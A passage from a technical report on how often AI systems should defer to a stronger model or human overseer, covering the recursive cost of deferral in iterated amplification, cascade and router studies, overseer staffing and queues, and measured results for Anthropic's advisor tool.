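When the deferral rate is 9%, the 1.7% of questions that take more than 100 calls account for about 72% of all calls. A trial of 100 questions has a 17% chance of including none of them, and the developer would then probably estimate an average of around 3 calls per question instead of 10. The developer would need roughly 8,000 questions to measure the average to within about one call.

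Epidemiologists see the same pattern in infections that spread too weakly to last. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the average size of such an outbreak as 1/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the average number of people each case infects. The average outbreak is 1.1 cases when R₀ is 0.1 and 10 cases when R₀ is 0.9, though much larger outbreaks are possible in the second case.

Outbreak sizes vary even more if some cases infect far more people than others. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, fitted a branching process to monkeypox outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s. When they allowed for large differences in infectiousness, the model predicted more isolated cases and more large outbreaks, but fewer medium-sized ones.

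Questions may differ in a similar way, because hard ones probably tend to have hard subquestions. Suppose the model defers a share d₀ of users' questions but a different share, d₁, of the subquestions that follow from them. The expected number of calls is then

1 + d₀k/(1 − d₁k)

Suppose a model defers 1% of users' questions, and each consultation involves ten subquestions. If the model also defers 1% of subquestions, it averages 1.1 calls per user question. If it defers 9% of them, the average is 2, and if it defers 10%, there is no finite average. A developer who measures deferral only on users' questions could therefore see a rate of 1% even when a small rise in subquestion deferral would make the average cost unbounded. Developers need to measure the rate among subquestions separately.

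### Depth limits and easier subquestions

The simplest way to prevent a runaway is to limit how many times a question can split. *AgentSpawn* (2026), a proposal for agents that write code, suggests allowing a parent, its children and its grandchildren, and no further levels. For a branching process that stops after n generations of descendants, *Precise Large Deviations for the Total Population of Heavy-tailed Critical Branching Processes* (2024) gives the average size, which in terms of d and k is

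(1 − (dk)ⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − dk)

With ten subquestions and a limit of two generations, a question uses 2.7 calls on average at a deferral rate of 9%, compared with 10 without the limit. At a rate of 20%, the average is 7 calls, but it would be infinite without the limit. The limit also removes extreme cases, because no question can use more than 111 calls.

The disadvantage is that the model has to answer every subquestion at the lowest level, however unsure it is. At a deferral rate of 9%, this would produce about seven forced answers for every 100 questions that users ask. They would all come from the hardest questions, where the developer most wanted the careful process. It might be safer to return no answer or to send the question to a person at that point, though the person would add to the cost.

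Costs can also stay finite without a limit if subquestions get easier, as IDA assumes. Suppose the model defers 20% of users' questions, 5% of their subquestions, 1% of the subquestions below those, and none after that. With ten subquestions per consultation, the expected number of calls is

1 + 2 + 1 + 0.1 = 4.1

On average, the original question leads to two subquestions, those lead to one more, and that leads to a tenth of one, for a total of 4.1 questions. If the rate had stayed at 20% at every level, the expected cost would have been infinite. A high deferral rate on users' questions is therefore tolerable if decomposition works well, though the expected cost is still 310% higher than that of the fast model alone.

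No one has measured how fast deferral rates fall from one level to the next in IDA. The multiplication example suggests a fast decline, and the chessboards with 15 knights suggest a slow one. A developer could estimate the decline cheaply by recording the deferral rate at each level on a sample of questions. If the number of deferred questions grows with each level, the process needs a depth limit.

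Deferral rates can also fall over time if the system reuses guidance from earlier deferrals. Wu and colleagues built a cascade in which the stronger model answers a deferred question and also writes a general strategy for similar ones. When a new question arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier questions and gives their strategies to the weaker model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weaker model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the stronger one, this reduced calls to the stronger model by up to 48%.

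In the simple case, 48% fewer deferrals means 48% less overhead. The effect is much larger near the threshold of the recursive case. With ten subquestions, reducing the deferral rate from 9% to 4.7% lowers the average number of calls from 10 to 1.9. Christiano's argument against Dai depended on one answer from the overseer settling many later cases, and this result gives it some support. But 48% is the best figure Wu and colleagues report, and the method is designed for streams of similar questions, so it would help less with questions unlike any the system has seen.

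### Waiting and staffing

Deferral also takes time, and the delays add up when an agent makes many decisions in a row. If the agent defers 1% of its decisions, the chance that it finishes a 100-decision task without waiting is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. So 63% of these tasks include at least one wait, and 26% include two or more. If each consultation takes an hour, the average task takes an hour longer. To keep 95% of these tasks free of waits, the agent could defer no more than about one decision in 2,000.

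*The Tail at Scale*, an article on large web services, gives the same 63% as the chance of delay for a request that needs replies from 100 servers at once, each slow 1% of the time. Even if only one reply in 10,000 is slow, a request that needs 2,000 servers has almost a one-in-five chance of delay. Those waits overlap, so the user waits only for the slowest server. An agent that needs each answer before its next step has to wait for every answer in turn.

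Web services can shorten these delays by sending a copy of a late request to a second server and using whichever reply arrives first. This works because the delay often isn't caused by the request. It would help little when an agent is waiting because its question is hard.

If people do the slow work, the developer also has to employ enough of them. Suppose a system makes ten million decisions a day, defers 0.1% of them, and each consultation takes a person one hour. That is 10,000 hours of work a day, or 1,250 people on eight-hour days. If people work five days a week and the system runs all seven, the developer needs to employ 1,750. At $100 an hour, the work costs $1 million a day, or 10 cents per decision. A fast answer costs 2.4 cents at the prices used earlier, so deferring one decision in a thousand makes the system more than five times as expensive as the fast model alone.

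Overseers can fall behind on busy days even when there are enough of them for the average workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can take in each period, because work that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. Suppose the developer above employs 5% more people than it needs on average, and the deferral rate doubles for a single day. The overseers finish that day 9,500 hours behind and, with only 500 spare hours a day, need another 19 days to catch up.

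*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies deferral in content moderation, where posts that an AI refers to human reviewers wait in a queue. Each referral makes later ones wait longer, so a consultation costs more when the reviewers are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore lets the cost of deferral vary with the state of the queue, and counts both the wait and the expert's review in that cost.

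A system that follows this approach would defer less when the queue is long. That makes sense for ordinary work, where a late answer may be worth less than a slightly worse one, but it is risky when the system defers to prevent serious mistakes. A sudden rise in deferrals may mean that the model is receiving unfamiliar inputs, and it would then answer more of them alone. The developer could avoid this by making the riskiest actions wait however long the queue is, but would then have to accept the delay or pay for overseers who are idle on most days.

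## How much have cascades and routers saved?

Nobody has measured a deferral rate for IDA, but many systems already pair a cheap model with a more expensive one. Researchers have tested such pairs on single questions with known answers, measuring how often the cheap model hands questions over and what that costs.

### Deciding before or after the first answer

A router chooses a model based only on the question. It can use the type of task, the amount of input text, and how tightly the request constrains the output. Length is a poor guide to difficulty. As Elbakoury and colleagues point out, a four-word question about whether a contract is valid may need legal expertise, while finding every email address in a long document is easy. Many routers use a small classifier, trained on past questions, to predict whether the cheap model's answer will be good enough.

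A cascade runs the cheap model first, then uses its answer to determine whether to defer to a more expensive one. Besides the probabilities and confidence ratings described earlier, it can use a separate model trained to score answers. A distilled policy that answers first and falls back on the amplified system is a cascade.

Routers and cascades should weigh cost differently. A router decides before either model has run, so choosing the expensive model adds only the difference between the two prices. A cascade decides after the cheap model has run, so consulting the expensive one adds its full price. If the expensive model costs 1.5 times as much as the cheap one, a router should compare the expected benefit with 0.5 times the cheap model's price, and a cascade should compare it with 1.5 times that price. Elbakoury and colleagues found that a cascade using the router's rule defers too often.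 With a cost ratio of 310, the two figures are 309 and 310, so the mistake would hardly matter for IDA.

The check in a cascade also affects how accurate the system can be. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Choosing between them at random gives 50% accuracy. A cascade whose check catches every wrong answer from the first model, and defers only those, gets 75%.

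That gain disappears if both models fail on the same questions. In another of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, half the questions are easy and half are hard. The cheap model gets only the easy ones right, while the expensive model gets all the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for 60% overall. If a perfect check defers the hard half to the expensive model, the combined accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%, no better than using the expensive model alone. A developer who applied the expensive model's overall accuracy to the deferred questions would wrongly expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%.

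Real checks also let wrong answers through. If a model extracts an account number, a date and a total from an invoice, a program can confirm that all three are present and correctly formatted, but an invented date would still pass. A check that accepts nearly everything makes a cascade look very cheap, so developers need to measure how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

### The first routers and cascades for language models

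Elbakoury and colleagues review the results of three systems from 2023 and 2024 that established the approach. FrugalGPT, a cascade of commercial models with a trained scorer, matched GPT-4's accuracy on the HEADLINES dataset at a fifth of the cost, and reported savings elsewhere reached 98%. Hybrid LLM, a router, sent 60% of queries to the stronger model of each pair. Compared with using the stronger model for everything, the quality score did not fall when the models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but it fell by 10.3% when a much weaker model replaced the smaller Llama. RouteLLM was trained on human preferences to decide when to use GPT-4 instead of the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. At the setting that recovered half the quality gap between them, the reported cost reductions were 3.66-fold on conversations, but only 1.49-fold on school mathematics and 1.41-fold on the general-knowledge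 test MMLU.

### A student that passes hard inputs to its teacher

The closest published experiment to a distilled policy with a fallback comes from image recognition. In *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans*, Rawat, Zaheer and colleagues (2021) distilled a large "teacher" network into a small "student" and kept both. The student answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the image to the teacher. Rawat and colleagues wanted a student that was accurate on easy inputs and could recognise hard ones, whereas ordinary distillation tries to make the student good at everything so that developers can discard the teacher.

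The researchers trained the student in several ways. In the main one, they treated 30 of the 100 classes of object in the CIFAR-100 image collection as easy. On the easy classes, the student copied the teacher's probabilities. On the other 70, it learnt from the correct label, with some of the probability spread evenly over all 100 classes, which taught it to be unsure about those images. At the strongest setting they tested on CIFAR-100, the correct class received about 41% and every other class 0.6%.

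They also compared two rules for deferral:

- Under the class rule, the student keeps an image if it thinks the object belongs to one of the 30 easy classes.
- Under the margin rule, it keeps an image if its top two probabilities are far enough apart. If it gives 50% to "fox" and 45% to "wolf", the margin is only 5 points and the image probably goes to the teacher.

The student, a ResNet-32, was right on 72% of images after ordinary distillation. The teacher, EfficientNet-L2, was right on 94.4% and has about a thousand times as many parameters. With the margin rule, the pair came close to the teacher's accuracy by deferring about 40% of images. A perfect rule would have deferred at most the 28% that the student got wrong.

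Rawat and colleagues report that pairing the student with the teacher used about 60% less computation than using the teacher for every image. But the teacher uses about 6,640 times as much computation per image as the student, so the pair still uses more than 2,600 times as much as the student alone.

The class rule deferred more, sending 74% of images to the teacher with the basic version of the training and reaching 88% accuracy. The rate was high mostly because 70% of the test images belonged to classes the student was supposed to defer. On images from the 30 easy classes, the student deferred 26% with the basic training and 16% with the stronger training, and accuracy was 88% both times. If 90% of images came from the easy classes, the stronger version would defer about 23% overall, compared with 68% in the balanced test.

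The special training made little difference to overall accuracy and mainly helped on the easy classes. Under the margin rule, a student trained by ordinary distillation also came close to the teacher by deferring about 40% of inputs. This is good news for IDA because it suggests that ordinary distillation can produce a usable signal of doubt.

In a separate test, the teacher was much closer to the student in size. It was a ResNet-56 with 75% accuracy, and the students were smaller versions of the same network. The best pair matched the teacher's accuracy with 45% less computation. Given the networks' sizes, that saving is possible only with a student of 8, 14 or 20 layers, which would have deferred about 43%, 32% or 21% of images respectively. A larger student defers less but needs more computation on every input, and with more than 20 layers, its own computation would have ruled out a 45%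 saving. IDA's developers would face the same tradeoff in choosing the size of the distilled policy.

The teacher in this experiment is a separate, far larger network, whereas the amplified system in IDA makes many calls to a model the same size as the distilled policy. A student a thousand times smaller than its teacher probably has to defer more often than a distilled policy would.

### How many models are worth having?

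In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades built from eight language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The five benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge, trivia, obscure facts and programming. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half the questions to search for the best models and confidence thresholds, and the other half to test the result. Bouchard repeated this with nine scores for deciding when to defer.

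Cascades of two models beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, averaged over budgets. Part of this gain comes from the cascades spending more, because single models have fixed prices and a developer whose budget falls between two of them has to buy the cheaper one and leave money unused. With one typical score, this extra spending equaled 35–60% of the budget. Bouchard does not report how much cascades save at equal accuracy.

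With the same score, the cascades deferred from 22% of programming questions to 43% of questions about obscure facts, again averaged over budgets. They went over budget on new questions in 26–50% of cases. The excess averaged 1.3–5.1% of the budget across all cases, including those that stayed within it. A developer with only 1% to spend on deferral would need a larger safety margin than that.

Bouchard also shows that, at the best thresholds, deferring a borderline question gives the same expected gain in accuracy per extra dollar at every threshold. If deferring gained two right answers per dollar at one threshold and only one at another, the developer could defer more at the first and less at the second, and get more right answers for the same money. With only two models, this condition gives the rule described earlier for choosing between the fast and slow processes.

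Allowing three, four or five models instead of two failed to improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. To find out why, Bouchard analysed how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. For the first model in the cascade, it was between 63% and 80%.

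That measure is not enough to predict how useful deferral will be. Suppose the first model's accuracy is p and the second's is q. The first model's score separates its own right and wrong answers with probability A, and it separates the second model's right and wrong answers with probability B. Bouchard proves that the advantage over deferring the same number of questions at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

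p(1 − p)(A − ½) − q(1 − q)(B − ½)

If p is 60%, q is 80% and A is 80%, the advantage is 7.2 points when the score does not predict the second model's mistakes (B = 50%). If the score predicts them as well as it predicts the first model's mistakes (B = 80%), the advantage falls to 2.4 points. Such a score identifies questions that are hard for both models, so the second model also gets many of the deferred questions wrong.

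Bouchard confirmed this with artificial scores that separated right from wrong answers 90% of the time. A third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only the current model's own mistakes, but it added nothing when they mostly reflected difficulty that the models shared. On mathematics and obscure facts, deferring by scores of the second kind was worse on average than deferring at random.

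This could be a serious problem for IDA, because the amplified system consists largely of calls to the same model that was unsure. If a question is hard because the model lacks a fact, its copies lack it too. Deferral would help most when a question is hard only because it has too many parts for one call.

The result about third models may not apply to IDA. The most accurate model in Bouchard's pool cost between 5 and 51 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the benchmark. The cost gap between a short consultation and an hour of an expert's time is much wider, so the middle stage described earlier could save money even if it adds no accuracy.

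### Predicting what the larger model will change

Most cascades defer the questions that the small model is likely to get wrong. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should instead predict rescues, which are cases where the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. Consulting the larger model improves accuracy only in these cases. If both models are wrong, the consultation wastes money, and if only the larger one is wrong, it lowers accuracy.

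Their method trains two small classifiers on questions that both models have already answered. One predicts the chance of a rescue and the other the chance of harm, using only information from the small model's call, such as its probabilities for each option and the length of the question. The system defers the questions where the predicted chance of rescue most exceeds the predicted chance of harm. If the predictions are accurate, this rule gives the highest expected accuracy for a fixed number of deferrals, because the system's accuracy is the small model's accuracy plus the net gain from the deferred questions.

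Elbakoury and colleagues give an example of how deferring based only on the smaller model's quality can go wrong. A larger model would raise the quality of one kind of answer from 0.79 to 0.80 and of another from 0.81 to 1.00. A rule that defers whenever quality is below 0.80 defers only the first kind and gains 0.01. Deferring the second kind instead would cost the same and gain 0.19.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on multiple-choice questions with two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which answered 61.8% and 68.9% of the questions correctly.

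| Rule for choosing which questions to defer | Accuracy when deferring 25% | Accuracy when deferring 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| Small model's uncertainty | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| Predicted error of the small model | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| Predicted rescue | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| Predicted rescue minus predicted harm | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A system that deferred questions at random would have to send about 82% of them to the larger model to reach 67.6% accuracy, whereas the cascade sends 25%. At a deferral rate of 50%, the cascade is more accurate than the larger model alone, because it keeps some of the smaller model's correct answers to questions the larger model would get wrong.

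A perfect deferral rule would do much better. The larger model corrects the smaller model's wrong answer on 12.4% of the questions and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 5.3%, so deferring only the 12.4% would give an accuracy of 74.2%. Some of the paper's other figures need caution, because at the higher deferral rates they imply corrections on more than 12.4% of the questions.

Bouchard's results support the main idea. Two of the nine scores predicted whether the next model would improve on the current one, and two others used the same information to predict only whether the current model was right. Predicting improvement added at most 0.6 points when the information was the probabilities of the model's words, and between 1.3 and 2.7 points on four benchmarks when it was a numerical summary of the question and the answer. It didn't help on general knowledge with either kind of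 information.

Developers of IDA would find it hard to predict when the slow process will make an answer worse, as teams of agents sometimes do. Training treats the amplified system's answer as correct, so a deferral rule trained on the same data would count every disagreement as a mistake by the fast model. Developers would need another way to determine which answers are right.

### When a second opinion makes things worse

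The best deferral rate can be zero. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied small models that return a verdict and a probability instead of writing text. The models judged whether a response contained a particular kind of error. For each kind, Liu and colleagues ran an unusual cascade in which the most accurate of these models answered first and passed its least confident cases to weaker ones.

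Accuracy was highest when the first model deferred 20–30% of cases for three kinds of error: claims that contradict known facts, fabricated claims, and claims that a supplied source does not support. Accuracy fell at higher rates. On these three kinds, the cascade beat its best member by 1.9 to 3.3 points. For contradictions within a response, no deferral rate above zero improved accuracy. For failures to follow instructions, the best cascade gained only 0.7 points. The models' confidence was least reliable on these last two kinds, and the weaker models did no better than the first model on the cases it was unsure about.

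On the three kinds of cases where deferral helped, the cascade matched or beat GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, at 1.2–3.3% of its cost. Almost all of that saving comes from how little the first model, pplx, costs to run, rather than from deferral. For claims checked against a source, pplx judged all 2,675 cases for 9 cents, whereas GPT-6 Sol cost $10.97. Deferring 20–30% of the cases raised the bill to about 13–16 cents and improved accuracy by 2 points. Liu and colleagues picked the best deferral rates on the same cases they used to report accuracy, but picking them on separate cases lowered accuracy by no more than 0.52 points.

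Their results also suggest that a more capable fast model would not necessarily be better at deferring when it is wrong. GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts. A rule that deferred only when its confidence fell below 90% would have missed 69% of its mistakes.

### Avoiding repeated deferrals

Systems can also save money by reusing help from earlier deferrals. The cascade by Wu and colleagues, which gives the weaker model strategies from the stronger one, cut fees by up to 50% compared with an ordinary cascade. There was plenty of room to improve on an ordinary cascade because the weaker model alone was right only 13–65% of the time on the four main benchmarks, so even a perfect rule for catching its mistakes would have deferred 35–87% of questions.

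Reusing whole answers is riskier. A semantic cache stores old answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cache on near-duplicate questions where the underlying facts had changed, and all 22 stored answers it returned were wrong. No model processed those questions, so no confidence check could catch the errors. Wu and colleagues' system still runs the weaker model on each new question, so the answer can reflect what has changed.

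A cache also leaves the models with a harder mix of questions, because the common, repeated ones it removes are often easy. In a test that Elbakoury and colleagues built to show this, multiplying the average cost before caching by the share of questions that remained underestimated the remaining model cost by 34%. Reusing guidance in IDA may likewise reduce the number of deferrals more than it reduces their total cost.

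### Measured deferral rates and their cost

The table lists the results with enough information to calculate both the saving and the overhead. Cost is measured as computation for the image networks, running time for the Qwen models, and price for the decision models. The three accuracy figures are for the fast system alone, the fast and slow systems together, and the slow system alone.

| Study and systems | Accuracy | Deferral rate (d) | Cost ratio (r) | Saving over the slow system | Overhead over the fast system |
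|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rawat and colleagues: ResNet-32 and EfficientNet-L2 | 72%, close to 94%, 94% | 40% | 6,640 | 60% | 266,000% |
| Rawat and colleagues: MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-L2 | 68%, 84%, 89% | 77% | 3,060 | 23% | 236,000% |
| Rawat and colleagues: small ResNets and ResNet-56 | 58–70%, 75%, 75% | 21–43% | 2.9–8 | 45% | 60–340% |
| Wang and colleagues: Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 61.8%, 65.0%, 68.9% | 10% | 1.5 | 25% | 15% |
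| Wang and colleagues: the same models | 61.8%, 67.6%, 68.9% | 25% | 1.5 | 10% | 38% |
| Wang and colleagues: the same models | 61.8%, 69.4%, 68.9% | 50% | 1.5 | −16% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues: pplx and jev, claims checked against a source | 82.7%, 84.6%, 82.5% | 20–30% | 2.5 | 29–39% | 49–74% |

The cascade of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol described earlier, which saved 54% compared with using Sol alone, belongs with these results.

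A cascade can take longer than the slow system it is supposed to replace. The larger Qwen model takes only about 1.5 times as long as the smaller one, so a cascade of the two stops saving time once the deferral rate passes 35%. At a deferral rate of 50%, the cascade takes 16% longer than the larger model alone.

None of these systems would fit within a 10% overhead. The lowest overhead is 15%, for a pair with a very low cost ratio, and that pair recovered less than half the gap between its two models. The cost ratios for IDA are probably much higher. Even the perfect rule for the Qwen models would defer 12.4% of questions. If each consultation cost 310 times as much as a fast answer, that rate would make the system about 39 times as expensive as the fast model alone.

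These experiments suggest that deferral rates of 20–40% are normal when a system tries to recover most of a stronger model's advantage, and that rates below 1% would be a large departure from current practice. The rates for IDA may differ, because developers choose how much accuracy to aim for, and most of these researchers sought the best accuracy or tried to match a stronger model. A developer with a tight budget could defer only the few inputs where a consultation would help most.

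All these savings were measured on benchmarks with known answers, and researchers used such answers to train the deferral rules, set the thresholds or choose the best rate. IDA is meant for questions whose answers nobody can easily check. Its developers could compare fast answers with the amplified system's on a sample of questions, but each comparison would require a full consultation.

The savings also depend on judging quality by average accuracy, which can hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 99% of requests and wrong on the other 1%, all of which are about dangerous drug combinations. If the expensive model is always right, a system that never defers to it keeps 99% of the expensive model's accuracy but gets every question about those combinations wrong. A target stated as a share of the stronger model's accuracy can also mislead. If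 the stronger model is right 99% of the time, a system that keeps 95% of that accuracy is right 94.05% of the time, so the error rate rises from 1% to almost 6%.

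## What happens when an agent consults a stronger model during a task?

In a cascade that handles single questions, the expensive model's answer replaces the cheap one's. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug or research a topic, so it can also get help with one decision and then continue alone. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a tool for this. A cheaper model, the executor, does the whole task and consults a stronger model, the advisor, when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably settle.

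The executor decides when to consult the advisor but cannot write a question. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, the server sends the advisor the full transcript, including the executor's instructions, every earlier step and every tool result. The advisor has no tools. Its reply, usually 400–700 tokens long, is a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The executor then continues with that advice in its transcript.

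### Anthropic's results

Anthropic tested its Sonnet 4.6 model with and without the more expensive Opus 4.6 as an advisor on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages. With the advisor, Sonnet solved 2.7 percentage points more problems, averaged over five trials of 300 problems, and cost 11.9% less per task. But Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, while the advised version had reasoning turned off and was given special instructions for coding. Some of the saving may therefore come from reasoning less, and the test cannot separate this from the effect of the advisor.

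The comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, is cleaner because reasoning was off in every run and the advised runs did not use the special instructions. Sonnet with an advisor again scored higher and cost less than Sonnet alone, so the saving does not depend entirely on turning reasoning off.

Haiku gained much more. On BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. The advised Haiku still scored 29% below Sonnet, but it cost 85% less per task, so each right answer cost about a fifth as much. It cost more than Haiku alone, but Anthropic does not report how much more.

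Later results also omit the cost of running the weaker model alone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 5 advised by Fable 5, a model above Opus. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the pair reached about 92% of Fable's score at 63% of its cost, with roughly one consultation per task.

### How advice can pay for itself

The formula used so far, 1 + dr, assumes that the fast model does the same amount of work whether or not it gets help. In a long task, good advice can save the executor from wrong turns. Let the cost of the task without advice be 1. If the executor asks for advice n times, each consultation costs a, and the advice removes a share s of the executor's own work, the total cost is

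1 − s + na

Consulting a stronger model saves money whenever the saving on the executor's work, s, is greater than the total cost of the consultations, na. For example, if the consultations cost 10% as much as an unadvised task, the executor must do 21.9% less work for an overall saving of 11.9%.

A consultation has to save enough steps to cover its cost, and August 2026 prices give a rough idea of how many. Suppose the transcript is 50,000 tokens long and the advisor, Opus 5, produces 1,600 tokens, including its reasoning. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the consultation costs $0.25 for input and $0.04 for output, or $0.29 in total. A typical step by the executor, Sonnet 5, might cost 1 cent to reread the stored transcript, 0.25 cents to process 1,000 new tokens and 0.5 cents to write 500 tokens. The consultation then costs as much as about 17 steps. With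 a transcript of only 10,000 tokens, it costs 9 cents, or about five of those steps. Early advice is therefore cheaper, and more work remains for it to shorten.

Stronger models often need fewer steps. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson et al., 2026), a study of coding agents, Haiku 4.5 averaged 80 steps on problems that took Opus 4.7 only 31. A plan from the stronger model might save the weaker one some of those extra steps. Anthropic says that advice on coding tasks gives better results at similar cost when it reduces the number of tool calls and shortens the conversation. It recommends one consultation after the weaker model has looked at a few files and, on difficult tasks, another after that model has written and tested its work.

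Consulting a stronger model can lower an agent's total cost by shortening the task, but a developer cannot count on this saving. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from ETH Zurich, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the executor with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the advisor. On 50 problems from SWE-benchVerified, a single plan from the advisor at the start raised the success rate from 18% to 24% and lowered the total cost from $11.48 to $10.90. On the study's other two benchmarks, an early plan raised the cost by 12–16%, and on one of them the success rate fell slightly.

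### What determines the price of advice

The length of the advice affects cost most when the transcript is short. Anthropic calls the advisor's output its largest cost driver. At Opus 5's prices, an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, so this is true only when the transcript is less than five times as long as the output.

On a hard reasoning benchmark, the advisor wrote an average of about 4,200–5,900 tokens per consultation when Anthropic set no limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, which the server also passes to the advisor, the average fell to 630–840 and almost no replies were cut off. A limit of 1,024 reduced the average to 370–480 but cut off about 10% of replies. Anthropic found no detectable loss of accuracy, though it tested only 40 problems per setting. With a 50,000-token transcript, reducing the output sevenfold would make the consultation only about 29% cheaper,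 because the advisor would still have to process the transcript.

Storing the transcript between consultations makes it cheaper to reread. With Claude Fable 5.2 as the advisor, reading 50,000 tokens for the first time costs 40 cents, and rereading them from storage costs 1 cent at Anthropic's prices. But storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and 2 times for an hour, according to *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026). If rereading costs a tenth of the input price, two readings with hourly storage cost 2.1 times as much as one ordinary reading, slightly more than the 2 times they would cost without storage. Three readings cost 2.2 times as much instead of 3. This fits Anthropic's advice to turn storage on only if the executor is likely to consult the advisor three or more times.

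Developers can limit the number of consultations in one turn and remove the advisor once a conversation has used up its budget. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, can only ask the model to consult more or less often. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* says that no setting in Claude Code caps or forces consultations, and that the advisor rereads the entire transcript at full price each time.

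Consulting a stronger model is a poor fit for short tasks with long instructions. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, tested it on ten invented insurance claims, running each setup twice. The instructions included a long underwriting manual, and the claims averaged only about three steps each.

| Setup | Average score out of 10 | Average cost per claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 5.5 | 1.9 cents |
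| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 as advisor | 8 | 11.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, alone | 8.5 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 as advisor | 8 | 6.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort, alone | 10 | 5.0 cents |
| Opus 5, low effort, alone | 10 | 12.1 cents |

Haiku with an advisor cost more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort and made more mistakes. The instructions and tool definitions were about 13,000 tokens long, so having Opus read them once cost 6.5 cents, more than three times what Haiku spent on a whole claim. There was also little work that advice could shorten. Ten claims are too few to compare similar scores, but the difference in cost is clear. A simpler change, storing the manual so that every claim could reuse it, cut Sonnet's cost at medium effort to 2.3 cents with no errors.

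### Asking too seldom, or at the wrong time

Lehrburger also found that the executor correctly decided the claims on which it asked for advice, and that its mistakes were borderline cases it decided alone. Recognising a hard case takes some of the judgement that the weaker model lacks, so Lehrburger suggests using an outside signal, such as the size of the payout or a fraud score, to determine when the executor must ask.

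Anthropic reports that executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks, and provides instructions meant to produce two or three consultations per task. It also tested a reminder that appears before the executor's second turn if the executor has not yet consulted the advisor. The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the executor would normally first consult the advisor at turn seven or later, the reminder was associated with a drop of 3–4 points. Most executors consulted the advisor immediately after the reminder, so the advisor saw a transcript with little in it, and the early consultation could replace a more useful later one.

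A strict rule about when to consult can also do harm. When Anthropic told Haiku to consult the advisor before its first change to any file, along with other guidance, Haiku's success rate rose by about 7.5 points on coding but fell by about 4 on web research. A similar rule made Opus consult more often on tasks where it had consulted too rarely, and its success rate on those tasks rose by 7–10 points. But Opus also consulted on tasks that needed no planning, and the overall effect on a mix of tasks was roughly zero.

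Sowietzki and colleagues trained a controller, ARIA, to decide when to consult the advisor. It makes this decision at certain points, such as before a new step, when progress stalls and before the final answer. The decision depends only on how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the executor has already had advice. During training, ARIA received a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, minus a small penalty for each consultation. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs.

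| Rule for consulting the advisor | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Overhead over the executor alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 0 | 18.0% | 0% |
| Once, at the start | 1 | 24.0% | −5% |
| When the model coordinating the task chooses | 0.41 | 29.3% | 37% |
| At random points | 2.53 | 28.0% | 51% |
| At fixed points based on Anthropic's guidance | 2.75 | 41.3% | 87% |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% | 92% |
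| Advisor does the whole task | – | 62.0% | 300% |

ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks than random timing with almost the same amount of advice. When the coordinating model chose when to consult, it requested advice rarely and made 77% of its requests in the last third of the task. It still did about as well as random timing with a sixth of the consultations, so its choice of when to consult had some value.

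On this benchmark, each of ARIA's consultations added about a third of the cost of an unadvised task, so a 10% budget allows about three consultations per ten tasks. Raising the charge for advice reduced ARIA's consultations to 1.55 per task, but its success rate fell to 29.3% and the overhead was still 45%. On the other two benchmarks, the overhead was 155% for command-line tasks and 53% for customer service. ARIA cost less than half as much as using the advisor throughout, but only the customer-service result is near the middle of the range between a 10% and a 100% budget.

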